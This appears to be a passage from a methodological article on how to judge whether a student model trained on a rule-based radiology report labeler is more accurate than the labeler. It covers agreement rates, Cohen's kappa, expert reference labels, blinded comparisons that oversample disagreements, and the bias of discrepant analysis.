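A student also cannot become much more accurate than its labeler without disagreeing with it often. *Beyond accuracy* (2020), which compares the errors of neural networks with those of people, gives 1 − |p − q| as the maximum consistency of two observers with accuracies p and q, where consistency is the share of items that both get right or both get wrong. After training on the clinician's labels, CheXpert++ scored 7.5 percentage points above the labeler, so it must have disagreed with the labeler on at least 7.5% of the expert-labelled sentences.

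A low disagreement rate also doesn't show that few of the labels are wrong. In the example, the disagreement rate is 0.2% and the labeler's error rate is 28%. In *Find, Count and Fix Wrong Labels from a Trained Model* (2026), models trained for 40 passes through the data disagreed with 0.0% to 1.9% of their training labels, although 8% to 58% of those labels were wrong. After only two passes, the disagreement rate was close to the true error rate because the models had not yet learned to reproduce the wrong labels.

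### A perfect student can score lower than a copy

Suppose that 100 of 1,000 reports describe a pneumothorax. The labeler has a sensitivity (recall) of 0.90, so it correctly labels 90 of the 100 reports that describe one. Its specificity is 0.95, so it correctly labels 855 of the 900 reports that do not. In total, it labels 945 reports correctly and 55 incorrectly.

A perfect student disagrees with the labeler on those 55 reports and agrees on the other 945, for an agreement rate of 94.5%. A student that copies the labeler exactly makes the same 55 errors, so its accuracy is only 94.5%. Its agreement rate is 100%, however, so choosing by agreement rate would favor it over the perfect student.

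Between these extremes, each error a student corrects raises its accuracy and lowers its agreement with the labeler. A student that corrected 20 of the 55 errors and made no new ones would be 96.5% accurate and agree with the labeler 98% of the time.

An agreement rate of 94.5% does not show that a student is good either. A student that made 55 new errors and corrected none of the labeler's would also agree with the labeler on 945 reports, but it would be right on only 890. The FDA guidance describes the same problem with medical tests. A new test can agree poorly with an older one because it is better or because it is worse, and no statistical method can determine which from the agreement alone.

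The perfect student's agreement rate equals the labeler's accuracy because a program that is always right agrees with the labeler exactly when the labeler is right. *Assessing Diagnostic Tests* describes this as a ceiling, since comparison with an imperfect reference limits a new test's measured accuracy to that of the reference. Measured accuracy falls furthest below true accuracy when the new test is much better than the reference. A program can score above the ceiling only by repeating some of the reference's errors, as the copy does.

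Whether an agreement rate overstates or understates the student's accuracy depends on those repeated errors. The agreement rate is P = r + i and the student's accuracy is r + c, so

A_S − P = c − i

The agreement rate is higher than the accuracy when inherited errors outnumber corrections, and lower when there are more corrections. In the FDA's example there were eight corrections and seven inherited errors, so the agreement rate of 95.9% was close to the new test's accuracy of 96.4%. In the example with 10,000 labels there were 12 corrections and 2,785 inherited errors, so the agreement rate was almost 28 percentage points higher than the accuracy.

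In *Detecting Errors and Estimating Accuracy on Unlabeled Data with Self-training Ensembles*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2021) estimated a model's accuracy without expert labels by counting an item as an error if a second model disagreed with the first. They noted that second models tend to make similar mistakes, which makes the first look too accurate, so they trained groups of models to disagree with the first wherever it seemed to be wrong. Training a student on a labeler's outputs does the opposite, because it rewards the student for repeating every error the labeler makes.

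According to *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022), the reference tests used to evaluate diagnostic tests are almost always imperfect, but evaluators commonly assume they are perfect. Making the same assumption about a labeler would give a perfect accuracy score to a student that copied all of its labels, including the wrong ones.

### Agreement by chance and Cohen's kappa

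Two programs can agree often without either of them reading the reports. If both label 90% of reports negative at random, they will agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82% of them. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this. It takes the agreement above the level expected by chance and divides it by the most there could have been:

κ = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For the perfect student and the labeler in the pneumothorax example, observed agreement is 0.945. The student labels 10% of reports positive and the labeler 13.5% (90 true positives and 45 false alarms). Two programs that gave out positive labels at those rates, but at random, would both say positive on 0.10 × 0.135 = 1.35% of reports and both say negative on 0.90 × 0.865 = 77.85%. Expected agreement is therefore 0.792, and

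κ = (0.945 − 0.792) / (1 − 0.792) = 0.74

The table adds the exact copy and a program that labels every report negative.

| Student | Accuracy | Agreement with the labeler | Kappa with the labeler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect | 100% | 94.5% | 0.74 |
| Exact copy of the labeler | 94.5% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Always negative | 90% | 86.5% | 0 |

Kappa gives a low score to the program that labels everything negative, but it still ranks the copy above the perfect student, with a wider gap than raw agreement shows. The formula uses only how often the programs agree and how often each of them gives each label. It doesn't use an expert's judgement, so kappa cannot distinguish a correction from a new error.

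The No Finding category shows how misleading a high agreement rate can be. CheXpert++ disagreed with the labeler on 0.58% of unseen sentences, and the labeler gave its more common label to 66.45% of all the unseen sentences. If CheXpert++ used the two labels about as often as the labeler did, chance agreement would be about 55% and kappa about 0.99. But the radiologist confirmed only 38% of the labeler's No Finding labels on whole reports.

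Kappa also depends on how common each label is, which makes it hard to compare between datasets. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* discusses two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88%. Both answered yes for 52 of those eyes and no for one, and kappa was only 0.18. When the researchers split the 53 almost evenly between yes and no, kappa rose to 0.77, although agreement was still 88%. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* calls this result a paradox, because people expect kappa to rise whenever agreement does.

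At the extreme, kappa is undefined. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, describes two AI graders that pass every piece of work. Their observed and expected agreement are both 100%, so the formula divides zero by zero.

Biswas (2016), in *Method Comparison Study for Diagnostic Devices with Dichotomous Output*, advises against both overall agreement and kappa as main measures, because both depend on how common the condition is and can give the same value to very different tests. The preferred measures in the FDA guidance are two separate agreement rates, one for items the reference labels positive and one for items it labels negative. In the pneumothorax example, the perfect student would agree with 67% of the labeler's positives and 99% of its negatives. These rates show that the disagreements are concentrated among the positives, but the exact copy of the labeler would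 still score 100% on both.

Error consistency, as *Beyond accuracy* calls it, is a version of kappa that uses expert labels to compare two classifiers' errors instead of their labels. It measures how often both are right or both are wrong on the same items, beyond what their accuracies would produce by chance. For the student and labeler with 10,000 labels, it is 0.996, because the student has copied the labeler's errors almost completely. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) adds that the measure can be high only when the two accuracies are similar, so a low value does not by itself show that two classifiers make different kinds of mistakes.

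### When agreement is evidence of correctness

An agreement rate becomes useful once someone has measured the labeler's accuracy on the same kind of items. Biswas makes this a condition for medical devices too: high agreement with an established device means something only if that device already has an acceptable level of performance. With both numbers, the student's accuracy must lie in the range

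P + A_L − 1 ≤ A_S ≤ 1 − |P − A_L|

If a labeler is 97% accurate and a student agrees with it on 99.8% of items, the student's accuracy is between 96.8% and 97.2%. If the student agrees on only 90% of items, its accuracy is between 87% and 93%. In that case the student disagrees with the labeler on 10% of items, but the labeler is wrong on only 3%, so most of the disagreements must be new errors and the low agreement rate is evidence against the student.

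The measurements have to come from the same population because both accuracy and agreement change with the mix of cases. In the FDA's example, 23% of the patients have the condition. Quadrupling the number of patients without it lowers that share to 7%. Both tests behave the same as before within each group, yet their overall agreement rises from 95.9% to 97.5%, and the older test's accuracy rises from 93.2% to 96.3%. But the new test's agreement with the older test's positive results falls from 90.9% to 76.8%. For report labelers, the wording of the reports also varies between hospitals.

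The labeler's error rate also has to be small compared with the differences being judged. Corrections and inherited errors can occur only where the labeler is wrong, so a student's accuracy differs from its agreement rate by at most the labeler's error rate. For two students, the difference in accuracy can depart from the difference in agreement by up to twice that rate, because one might inherit all the labeler's errors while the other corrects them all.

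Suppose one student agrees with the labeler on 97% of items and another on 92%. If the labeler is wrong on 1% of items, the first student is three to seven percentage points more accurate. If the labeler is wrong on 5%, the second student could be up to five points more accurate. The gap would be that large if the first student repeated all the labeler's errors, the second corrected them all, and each made new errors on another 3% of items.

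Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove a tighter version of this margin in *K2P*. The labeler's errors can distort a comparison between two students only on items where the students' answers differ, so the margin is twice the share of items on which the students differ and the labeler is wrong. A labeler with many errors can therefore still rank two students correctly if both repeat nearly all of its errors. But if two students agree with a 72% accurate labeler on 99.8% and 99.6% of items, both are within half a percentage point of 72% accuracy, and the difference between their agreement rates does not show which is more accurate.

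Agreement would be much more informative if the student's errors had nothing to do with the labeler's. Suppose there are two labels and the labeler flips the correct one at random on a share η of items, less than half. The student then agrees with the labeler when both are right or both are wrong, and Zhang and colleagues give the result as

P = η + (1 − 2η) × A_S

With η = 0.1, a student that is 95% accurate agrees with the labeler on 86% of items, and one that is 90% accurate agrees on 82%. The more accurate student always has the higher agreement rate, though the students differ less in agreement than in accuracy. Some research on noisy labels depends on a similar assumption. *Robustness of Accuracy Metric and its Inspirations in Learning with Noisy Labels* (2020), for instance, assumes that the noisy label is independent of the classifier's output given the true label.

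Zhang and colleagues also have evidence that agreement can be a useful guide. They chose written instructions for two small language models by how often the models' answers matched those of a larger model, without using any correct answers. The instructions improved average accuracy in seven of eight combinations of task and model. On average, the results were only about half a percentage point below those of a method that used correct answers. However, the small models were not trained on the larger model's answers, so they had less opportunity to learn its individual mistakes.

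A student model can easily learn a rule-based labeler's errors, because the labeler makes them on particular wordings and the student sees those wordings in training with the wrong labels. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (2026) shows how much shared errors matter for two readers with error rates of 10% and 5%. If their errors are independent, both are wrong on 0.5% of items, but if the errors overlap as much as possible, both are wrong on 5%. With only two possible labels, the independent readers would agree on 86% of items, and about 0.6% of the labels they agreed on would be wrong. The overlapping readers would agree on 95% of items, and 5.3% of those labels would be wrong.

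If a student agrees with the labeler more often than the labeler is correct on the same items, the student must have repeated some of the labeler's errors. For example, if the labeler is 95% accurate, the two can agree on correct labels for at most 95% of items. A student that agrees with it on 99.8% has therefore repeated its mistakes on at least 4.8% of all items. This calculation doesn't require an expert to review the student's output.

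## Choosing the expert judgement to check against

An agreement rate narrows down a student's accuracy only if someone has also compared the labeler with experts, and the result of that comparison depends on what the experts judged. One radiologist might judge whether a report describes an enlarged heart, and another whether the X-ray shows one. If the heart is enlarged but the report doesn't mention it, "no mention" is the right label for the report, but anyone who needs labels for the images will count it as a miss. If a student guessed "positive" from other clues in the text, its label would be correct for the image even though it was wrong for the report.

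### What the report says and what the image shows

Jain, Nguyen and colleagues (2021) compared the two kinds of label on 500 Stanford X-rays in *VisualCheXbert*. Five radiologists looked at each image, without the report or the patient's history, and voted on whether each finding was present. One radiologist labeled the reports by reading only the impression, the short summary in each report, without seeing the image. On the eight findings with at least 50 positive images, the report labels had an average F1 of 0.47 to 0.56 against the image labels, and a Cohen's kappa of 0.31 to 0.43. The lower figures come from counting every uncertain report label as wrong, and the higher figures from counting every one as right.

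The direction of the disagreement varied by finding:

| Finding | Positive on the image only | Positive in the report only | Explanation from a radiologist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Enlarged cardiomediastinum | 223 | 5 | Report readers left broad categories blank when a narrower one applied |
| Cardiomegaly | 101 | 15 | Intensive-care reports often omit it unless it has changed |
| Edema | 26 | 49 | The report's writer could compare earlier images |
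| Pleural effusion | 11 | 65 | The same, and radiologists set different thresholds |

The disagreement on enlarged cardiomediastinum probably comes mostly from the instructions. Cardiomegaly is a narrower category within it, so the report reader left the broad category blank whenever cardiomegaly was positive, while the image readers judged each category separately. For effusions, by contrast, a radiologist who reports a "trace residual" effusion is relying on an earlier image on which the fluid was obvious, and a radiologist who sees only the new image may reasonably call it clear.

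Jain and colleagues then built VisualCheXbert, a labeler that reads reports but tries to predict the image labels. They trained a model on Stanford images, used it to estimate the findings in the Boston images, and trained a BERT model to predict those estimates from the Boston reports. A final statistical step turned BERT's probabilities into positive or negative labels. VisualCheXbert had an average F1 of 0.68 against the image labels, compared with 0.54 for the CheXpert labeler, a gain of 0.14 (95% confidence interval 0.12 to 0.17).

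Most of this gain was possible without a better reading of the reports. When Jain and colleagues added only a statistical step to the CheXpert labeler, predicting each image label from the labeler's outputs, the average rose to 0.65. That step can learn, for example, that an enlarged heart usually comes with an enlarged cardiomediastinum. Enlarged cardiomediastinum alone accounted for nearly half of VisualCheXbert's gain, and the changes for edema, effusion and support devices were within the margin of error. Both statistical steps also learned from expert image labels, which the unmodified labeler never had.

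VisualCheXbert matched the image labels better than the radiologist who read the reports did, by 0.12 to 0.21, but this does not mean it extracts what the reports say more accurately. The CheXpert labeler scored 0.54 against the image labels, already within that radiologist's range of 0.47 to 0.56. A student model that corrected all of the labeler's mistakes in interpreting reports might therefore match the image labels hardly any better than the labeler does.

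ChestX-ray14 is the older collection that Peng and colleagues' program had labelled. In *Exploring large scale public medical image datasets* (2019), the radiologist Oakden-Rayner checked its labels against the images and found that positive labels were right less often than the collection's documentation stated, mostly by 10% to 30%. Radiology reports describe images incompletely, partly because radiologists write them for doctors who already know the patient.

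However, many labels match neither the image nor the report. When an expert in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence* disputed a label, the report usually supported the expert. Those labels look like the labeler's errors in reading the report, which a student model could correct from the text.

Judging what a report says also requires choosing which section to use. Fytas and colleagues found that labels from the findings section, which describes the image in detail, can differ substantially from labels for the impression of the same report. Image labels matched the findings section with a kappa of 0.45 for pleural effusion and only 0.08 for consolidation. The labels in the Boston collection come from a mix of sections. Johnson and colleagues ran the labeler on the impression in the 82% of reports that had one, and otherwise on the findings section or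 the last section.

### The same labeler at two hospitals

The CheXpert labeler did worse on reports from Boston than on reports from Stanford, where Irvin and colleagues developed it. The table gives its F1 on the 1,000 Stanford reports and on the 687 Boston reports, with the Boston figures taken from the first version of Johnson and colleagues' paper. The three tasks are detecting mentions of a finding, recognising denials and recognising doubt.

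| Task | Stanford, plain average | Boston, plain average | Stanford, weighted | Boston, weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mention | 0.948 | 0.874 | 0.969 | 0.930 |
| Negation | 0.899 | 0.565 | 0.952 | 0.846 |
| Uncertainty | 0.770 | 0.470 | 0.848 | 0.628 |

The plain average counts every finding equally, while the weighted average gives more weight to common ones. McDermott and colleagues quote only the plain averages, which make the labeler's decline on negation look larger than it was for most mentions. Over half of that decline comes from pleural other, fracture and support devices, for which the Boston F1 is exactly zero. Radiologists seldom explicitly deny these findings, so each zero may be based on only a few reports. When these three findings are excluded, the decline in the plain average is from 0.92 to 0.73.

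The published averages for uncertainty understate the decline because the Stanford average covers 12 findings and the Boston average covers ten. On the ten shared findings, the average fell from 0.82 to 0.47.

The hospitals' wording probably explains only part of the decline. Irvin and colleagues drew their reports at random, while Johnson and colleagues chose theirs so that every finding would be represented, which changes the mix of easy and difficult cases. Two radiologists labelled the Stanford reports and settled their differences by discussion, but only one labelled the Boston reports. That radiologist was a co-author of the CheXpert paper and followed its guidelines, so a different understanding of the categories probably explains little of the decline.

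Published scores can differ widely even for one labeler and one set of reports. In *Automated Radiology Report Labeling in Chest X-Ray Pathologies*, Abdullah and Kim (2025) report an average F1 of 0.886 for the CheXpert labeler on the 687 Boston reports, where Smit and colleagues had measured 0.743. The difference probably comes from how the scores were averaged. Abdullah and Kim also credit the expert labels to two radiologists, although Johnson and colleagues describe one. Anyone planning to use the labeler at a third hospital would learn more from a sample of that hospital's reports, labelled under a known procedure, than from any of these figures.

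### A reference made from the rules' own output

A reference can favour one system if that system determines what the experts see, even when they answer the right question about the right reports. Fink, Bischoff and colleagues (2026), in *Who labels best?*, compared eight radiologists, a rule-based program and 22 language models on 2,923 CT reports about pulmonary embolism, a blood clot that blocks an artery in the lung. The reports followed a template with 14 fields, such as where the clot was and whether the right side of the heart was under strain. The radiologists, program and models converted the text of each field into one of a fixed set of values, so the study tested reading of the reports, not the images.

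| Labeler | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Rules alone | 0.81 | 98.5% |
| Eight radiologists, pooled | 0.92 | 99.5% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.98 | 99.4% |
| Falcon3-10b, a small open model | 0.98 | 99.5% |
| Rules, with a language model for the fields they rejected (median) | 0.99 | 99.8% |

The language models varied a great deal. Their median F1 was 0.95, and the weakest, a very small model, scored 0.65.

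Fink and colleagues built the reference from the rules' own output. The rules processed 40,922 fields, and the researchers excluded the 146 that the rules found empty. In another 769, the text did not match any permitted value or contradicted another field. Two senior radiologists read those, supplied a value for 647 and left 122 unresolved. The other 40,007 fields went into the reference as the rules had labelled them.

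This procedure favours the rules. On 98% of the scored fields, the rules could not be marked wrong, while a radiologist or language model that gave a different answer was marked wrong even if the rules had misread the report. The rules lost points only on the 647 fields that the radiologists filled in, where the rules had rejected the text without assigning a value. Their F1 of 0.81 therefore reflects how often the reports departed from the template and does not measure how often the rules assign a wrong value.

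To look for such hidden errors, Fink and colleagues compared 400 of the accepted fields with labels that the eight radiologists had given independently. The labels matched on 399, and the radiologist was wrong on the other. The rules evidently misread few fields, but finding no errors in 400 is still compatible with an error rate of up to about 0.75%, or 300 of the accepted fields. That many errors would exceed the combined system's lead over the radiologists (99.8% against 99.5%), which is only about 120 fields. The audit also covered only reports in which the rules had accepted every field, and those are probably the easiest to read.

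The best language models beat the rules even though the reference favoured the rules, so that result is reliable. The combined system's first place is less certain, because the system keeps every value the rules accepted and so shares their advantage. The F1 scores also exaggerate the difference between radiologists and language models. Both got about 99.5% of fields right, so the gap between 0.92 and 0.98 probably comes from mistakes on rare values, which can affect an averaged F1 much more than accuracy.

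A fairer reference would have come from radiologists who labelled a random sample of all the fields without seeing the rules' output. The eight radiologists had labelled every report that way, but the study treated their labels as one of the methods being compared.

### When experts disagree

Those eight radiologists hardly ever disagreed. Their kappa was 0.985 on the 120 reports that all of them labelled, because a menu of permitted values leaves little to interpret. Free text leaves much more to interpret, and the two clinicians who labelled single sentences in the CheXpert++ study agreed on 78.2% of them.

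Disagreement between experts limits how high any program can score, but the limit can be higher than their agreement rate. Suppose the two clinicians, who agreed on 78.2% of sentences, were equally accurate, made their mistakes independently and spread them evenly over the three wrong labels. Each would then be right on about 88% of sentences, so a perfect program would score about 88% against either clinician.

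A majority vote among experts can raise the limit. If three experts are each right 85% of the time on a yes-or-no question and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 94% of the time. With five experts, it is right 97% of the time. Irvin and colleagues labeled the images in their validation set by a vote of three radiologists and those in their test set by a vote of five. But voting wouldn't correct a mistake that all the experts share, for example if the guidelines led all five to misread "heart size is stable" in the same way.

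Voting does worse still when the experts' usual mistake is to overlook something. Cecil and Freedman (2026), in *Beyond Majority Vote*, asked medical professionals, students and AI researchers to mark factual errors in chatbot answers to medical questions. At least two people checked each of 1,741 passages, but in only six passages did everyone who checked agree that there was an error. Cecil and Freedman then had GPT-5 search for errors and sent 834 passages, most of them disputed, to a second group of judges, who found errors in more than half. A single first-round annotator had found 21% of the errors identified by the medical experts in the second group. If three such annotators worked independently, a majority of them would find only about 11%, because the two who missed an error would usually outvote the one who noticed it.

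GPT-5's measured precision as an error detector depended heavily on the choice of reference. Its precision was 2% against the passages on which the first-round annotators were unanimous, and 90% after the medical experts had ruled on the doubtful passages. The higher figure probably overstates its precision, because its flags helped decide which passages the experts saw, and the experts read its comments before giving their final answers. New runs of GPT-5 that played no part in the selection scored lower.

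Sending disputed items to a further expert, which researchers call adjudication, is a good remedy for oversights, but a different expert might give a different answer. Two medical experts ruled on 114 of the passages and agreed on 92, or 81%. Krippendorff's alpha, which adjusts for chance much as kappa does, was only 0.05. The experts said "error" 89% of the time, and two people who said so at random that often would agree on 80% of passages. Alpha was low partly because nearly every passage selected already looked suspicious. But the experts still disagreed on 22 passages, and if only one of them had ruled, those 22 rulings would have entered the reference as settled. The fact-checkers, whose job was to compare each passage with published sources, agreed on only two thirds of the passages that two of them judged.

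When qualified people still disagree after careful reading, it makes more sense to keep all their labels and score the student and the labeler against each expert separately than to merge the labels into one reference. If the student scores higher against every expert, nobody has to decide which expert was right. A merged reference would also hide cases where the ranking depends on the expert.

### Setting up the comparison

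The question for the experts should be chosen first, because it determines which differences count as errors. In *Reporting Practice Matters* (2026), raters treat two reports as equivalent if a treating physician would reach the same diagnosis and make the same decisions from either, so "airspace opacity" in one report can match "consolidation" in the other. The CheXpert scheme has a separate category for each, so a student that replaced one with the other would make an error under that scheme, even though a treating physician might not care. Training an image model requires image labels, while finding every report that mentions a fracture requires report labels. For report labels, the question should also specify which section to use and how to handle doubtful or missing mentions.

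Vague definitions may cause more disagreement than difficult images. *CheXthought* (2026) collected at least two independent readings for each of 22,712 chest X-rays and concluded that disagreement came mainly from ambiguity in the labels rather than the rarity of the findings. The two radiologists in Irvin and colleagues' study wrote down their labelling conventions before they started. A short trial on a few dozen items would show which conventions still need work.

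The raters should be people who can answer that question. Experience matters for image labels, up to a point. In *CheXthought*, senior radiologists agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.74, compared with 0.50 for doctors in their second year after medical school. Most of the improvement came by the middle of specialist training. Copying values out of a structured report takes less expertise, and five of the eight radiologists in Fink and colleagues' study were still in training. At least one rater should have had no part in writing the rules or labelling the student's training data, so that the student cannot improve its score simply by learning one person's habits.

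Raters should then label the items without seeing any system's output. In *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, the experts saw the existing label and could only agree or disagree with it, so they may have accepted doubtful labels that they would not have chosen themselves. Cecil and Freedman warn that a persuasive but mistaken comment can similarly sway an expert. Hiding which system produced a label, as McDermott and colleagues did, prevents favouritism but still focuses the expert on the labels shown. This is fine for choosing between two systems but a poor way to build a reference for accuracy, because the expert may never think of the right answer if neither system gave it.

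Agreement has to be measured before the raters discuss their answers, because the discussion is meant to make them agree. Fink and colleagues measured it at this stage and found that their two senior radiologists agreed on 763 of the 769 rejected fields, before they settled the other six. The figure is most useful separately for each finding and label, because an overall rate can hide very poor agreement on one combination, such as uncertain cardiomegaly. If agreement on a label is poor, adding raters will not help much until someone clarifies its definition.

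The researchers can choose between a vote, adjudication and separate labels only after that, and they should choose before they see how the student and the labeler score. Otherwise they could pick whichever reference favours their own system, and Cecil and Freedman's precision figures of 2% and 90% show how much the choice can change a score. If they choose adjudication, the adjudicators should also see some items on which everyone agreed, because any errors that all the first-round raters missed will be among those. Google Research's *Developing Deep Learning Models for Chest X-rays with Adjudicated Image Labels* used a panel of radiologists to settle the reference labels and had four other radiologists read the same images independently. Scoring those four against the panel's labels shows how well a qualified person does, and a model's score can then be compared with theirs.

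## Comparing student and labeler with few expert labels

Giving the experts a random sample of items is a poor choice if the student and the labeler seldom disagree. If they agree on 98% of items, a random sample of 400 will contain only about eight disagreements, and only those eight provide evidence about which program is more accurate. But a computer can find all the disagreements by comparing the two sets of labels across the whole collection. The evaluator can therefore give the experts far more disagreements than a random sample would contain, and correct for the oversampling when calculating the results.

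The FDA guidance describes a similar design for diagnostic tests when it is impractical to use the reference standard on every patient. Every patient takes both the new test and the older one. All patients whose two results disagree then get the reference standard, as does a random sample of those whose results agree.

### A blinded comparison

For a student and its labeler, the procedure could look like this:

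1. Run both programs on items that the student did not see in training, and separate the agreements from the disagreements.
2. Draw a random sample from each group, and record how many items each sampled item represents.
3. Mix the two samples, and remove anything that identifies a program or shows whether the programs agreed.
4. Ask at least two raters to label every item separately, from the text alone.
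5. For the disagreements, show each rater the two programs' labels in random order. The rater can choose either label or answer "both acceptable", "both wrong" or "cannot tell".
6. Calculate the results for each rater, weighting every item by the number of items it represents.

The items must be new because a student may reproduce the labeler's output almost exactly on text it has trained on, as CheXpert++ did. Raters write down their own labels before they see the programs' labels, which also provides an independent check on the items where the programs agree. Without the options "both wrong" and "cannot tell", raters would have to guess, and each guess would count in favour of one of the programs.

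### A worked example

Suppose a student and a labeler both label 20,000 new reports for pleural effusion and disagree on 400 of them. The experts have time for 400 reports, so the evaluator draws 200 from the disagreements and 200 from the 19,600 agreements. One rater's judgements are:

| Sample | Student right | Labeler right | Both wrong | Cannot tell | Reports each item represents |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
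| 200 disagreements | 104 | 60 | 30 | 6 | 2 |
| 200 agreements | 184 | 184 | 16 | 0 | 98 |

Without weights, the student appears to be right on 288 of the 400 reports, or 72%, and the labeler on 244, or 61%. Both figures are far too low because half the sample consists of disagreements, which make up only 2% of the collection. With weights, the student is right on 104 × 2 + 184 × 98 = 18,240 of the 20,000 reports, or 91.2%. The labeler is right on 60 × 2 + 184 × 98 = 18,152, or 90.8%. The student is right on 88 more reports than the labeler, a difference of 0.44 percentage points.

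These figures count neither program as right in the six "cannot tell" cases. The student's lead would be 0.38 points if the labeler was right in all six, and 0.50 points if the student was.

The same sign test as for the CheXpert++ preferences shows whether the lead could be due to chance. The rater favoured one program in 164 disagreements, and the student won 104 of these. That is 3.4 standard deviations more than the 82 it would win on average if the programs were equally good, and the probability of a result at least this lopsided is below 0.001. McNemar's test, the usual test for paired yes-or-no results, is the same calculation squared:

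(104 − 60)² / (104 + 60) = 11.8

Anything above 3.84 is significant at the 0.05 level.

For an interval, let w_S and w_L be the shares of sampled disagreements in which the student and the labeler are right, here 0.52 and 0.30. The standard error of the difference between them is

√[(w_S + w_L − (w_S − w_L)²) / n] = √[(0.82 − 0.22²) / 200] = 0.062

The 95% interval for the difference is therefore 0.22 ± 0.12. Multiplying by the disagreement rate of 2% gives a lead of between 0.20 and 0.68 percentage points. With 400 random reports, the margin would have been about ±1.25 percentage points. The evaluator would have needed about 10,600 random reports to match the precision of the interval above.

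The accuracies are much less certain. The student's 95% interval runs from about 87.5% to 94.9%, and nearly all of that uncertainty comes from the 200 agreements, each of which represents 98 reports. If the main goal is to measure the student's accuracy, the experts should spend more of their time on agreements.

A second rater might split the disagreements 96 to 66. The student's lead would be 0.30 points, with a probability of about 0.02. Both raters would favour the student but differ on how much better it is. Reporting their results separately shows that difference, while pooling them as if they came from 400 different disagreements would make the evidence look stronger than it is.

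The experts need to judge more disagreements when their preferences are likely to be more evenly split between the student and the labeler. If the true split is 69 to 31, as in the CheXpert++ study, an 80% chance of reaching significance at the 0.05 level requires about 52 judgements that favour one program or the other. A 60 to 40 split requires about 194, and a 55 to 45 split requires about 780.

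Like the sign test for CheXpert++, these calculations assume independent judgements, but several labels from one report are not independent. Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) show in *Adapt or Calibrate?* how this assumption can mislead. They had five models answer each of a set of questions about medical images and looked for a confidence level above which, on average, at most 20% of answers would be wrong. When they counted the five answers to a question as separate observations, their method accepted 26.9% of answers, but the error rate on new questions was 20.9%, above the 20% limit. When they counted each question once, it accepted only 6.0%, with an error rate of 9.1%. An evaluator can avoid the problem by sampling one label per report or by resampling whole reports when calculating the interval.

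### What the disagreements can settle

The student's lead does not depend on how the rater judged the agreements, because they cancel out of the difference in accuracy. If the rater had found only 120 of the 200 agreements correct, both accuracies would have been near 60%, and the student's lead would still have been 0.44 points. An evaluator who sends only disagreements to the experts can therefore learn which program is more accurate and by how many points, but not whether either is accurate enough to use.

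Li, Miao and colleagues (2026) used a blinded comparison of this kind in *JEV-as-a-Judge* to check two models that grade other models' answers. JEV, a commercial model that returns only a verdict and its probabilities, costs 0.36% as much as GPT-6, the other model. Li and colleagues took 990 items from three public benchmarks. In RewardBench and JudgeBench, the models choose the better of two answers, and in HaluEval they decide whether the supplied evidence supports an answer.

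A member of the research team reviewed all 108 items on which exactly one model matched the benchmark's label, all 55 on which neither did, and 20 control items on which both did. The reviewer did not see the labels, the models' verdicts or the group an item came from, and the two answers appeared in an order unrelated to the original. The reviewer could choose "both acceptable", "neither acceptable" or "cannot determine", which the table combines as undecided.

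| Benchmark | Items | GPT-6 right | JEV right | Undecided | JEV's lead by benchmark labels | JEV's lead by human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | 400 | 17 | 5 | 7 | −1.3 points | −3.0 points |
| JudgeBench | 350 | 57 | 1 | 11 | −14.6 points | −16.0 points |
| HaluEval | 240 | 8 | 2 | 0 | +0.8 points | −2.5 points |

On HaluEval, the human labels reversed the ranking, but the reversal is based on only ten disagreements. Li and colleagues give a 95% interval of −5.0 to −0.4 points, which excludes zero, but a sign test on the eight-to-two split gives a p-value of 0.11. The same test gives a p-value of 0.02 for RewardBench and a negligible one for JudgeBench.

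The reviewer also found many errors in HaluEval's labels, siding with the models on 24 of the 26 items where both contradicted the label. Correcting the labels raised JEV's accuracy from 87.5% to 95.8% and GPT-6's from 86.7% to 98.3%. These corrected accuracies are less reliable than the difference between the models, because they depend on the label being right wherever both models match it. The reviewer checked six of the 204 such items. All six labels were right, but that result is compatible with errors in well over a third of the rest. Li and colleagues therefore present the corrected figures as a sensitivity analysis, not as new accuracy scores.

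The review protocol called for a second human reviewer, but Li and colleagues used a language model, Claude Fable 5.1, which agreed with the human on only 58% of the RewardBench items. One of the paper's authors then decided the 39 items on which the two differed, after seeing the overall results but not the details of individual items. The JudgeBench result is lopsided enough to hold even if the reviewers made many errors, but the RewardBench result is less secure because its verdicts depended more on who was judging.

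### Discrepant analysis

Medical laboratories have long used a shortcut called discrepant analysis or discrepant resolution. The laboratory compares a new test with an older one and retests only the patients on whom they disagree. Where the retest contradicts the older test, the laboratory changes the older test's result, then calculates the new test's performance from the revised table. Retesting disagreements is a reasonable way to learn which test is right more often, but the revised table is misleading because it treats every agreement as correct.

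In the FDA's example of 220 patients, 51 have the condition and the new test detects 44 of them, so its sensitivity is 86.3%. Retesting the nine patients on whom the two tests disagree supports the new test in eight cases. The revised table has 46 apparent positives, of which the new test detects 45, for an apparent sensitivity of 97.8%. Six patients with the condition tested negative on both tests, so nobody retested them and the table counts them as healthy.

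Revising the table can only increase agreement, because it can turn a disagreement into an agreement but never the reverse. In the example, agreement rises from 95.9% to 99.5%. The FDA points out that even a coin toss would increase agreement. Tossing one for each of the nine patients would raise it to 98.0% on average.

*Quantifying the bias associated with use of discrepant analysis* found that the bias usually makes a test look better than it is. *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* (Umemneku Chikere, Wilson and colleagues, 2019), a review of 209 articles, reports that methodologists typically advise against discrepant analysis for this reason. Some newer versions also retest a sample of the agreements, but the review calls for more research on whether they remove enough of the bias. The FDA considers unbiased estimates possible only if the retest is a reference standard and covers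 at least some of the agreements. Having experts judge a correctly weighted random sample of the agreements, as in the pleural effusion example, meets these conditions if their judgement is an acceptable reference standard.

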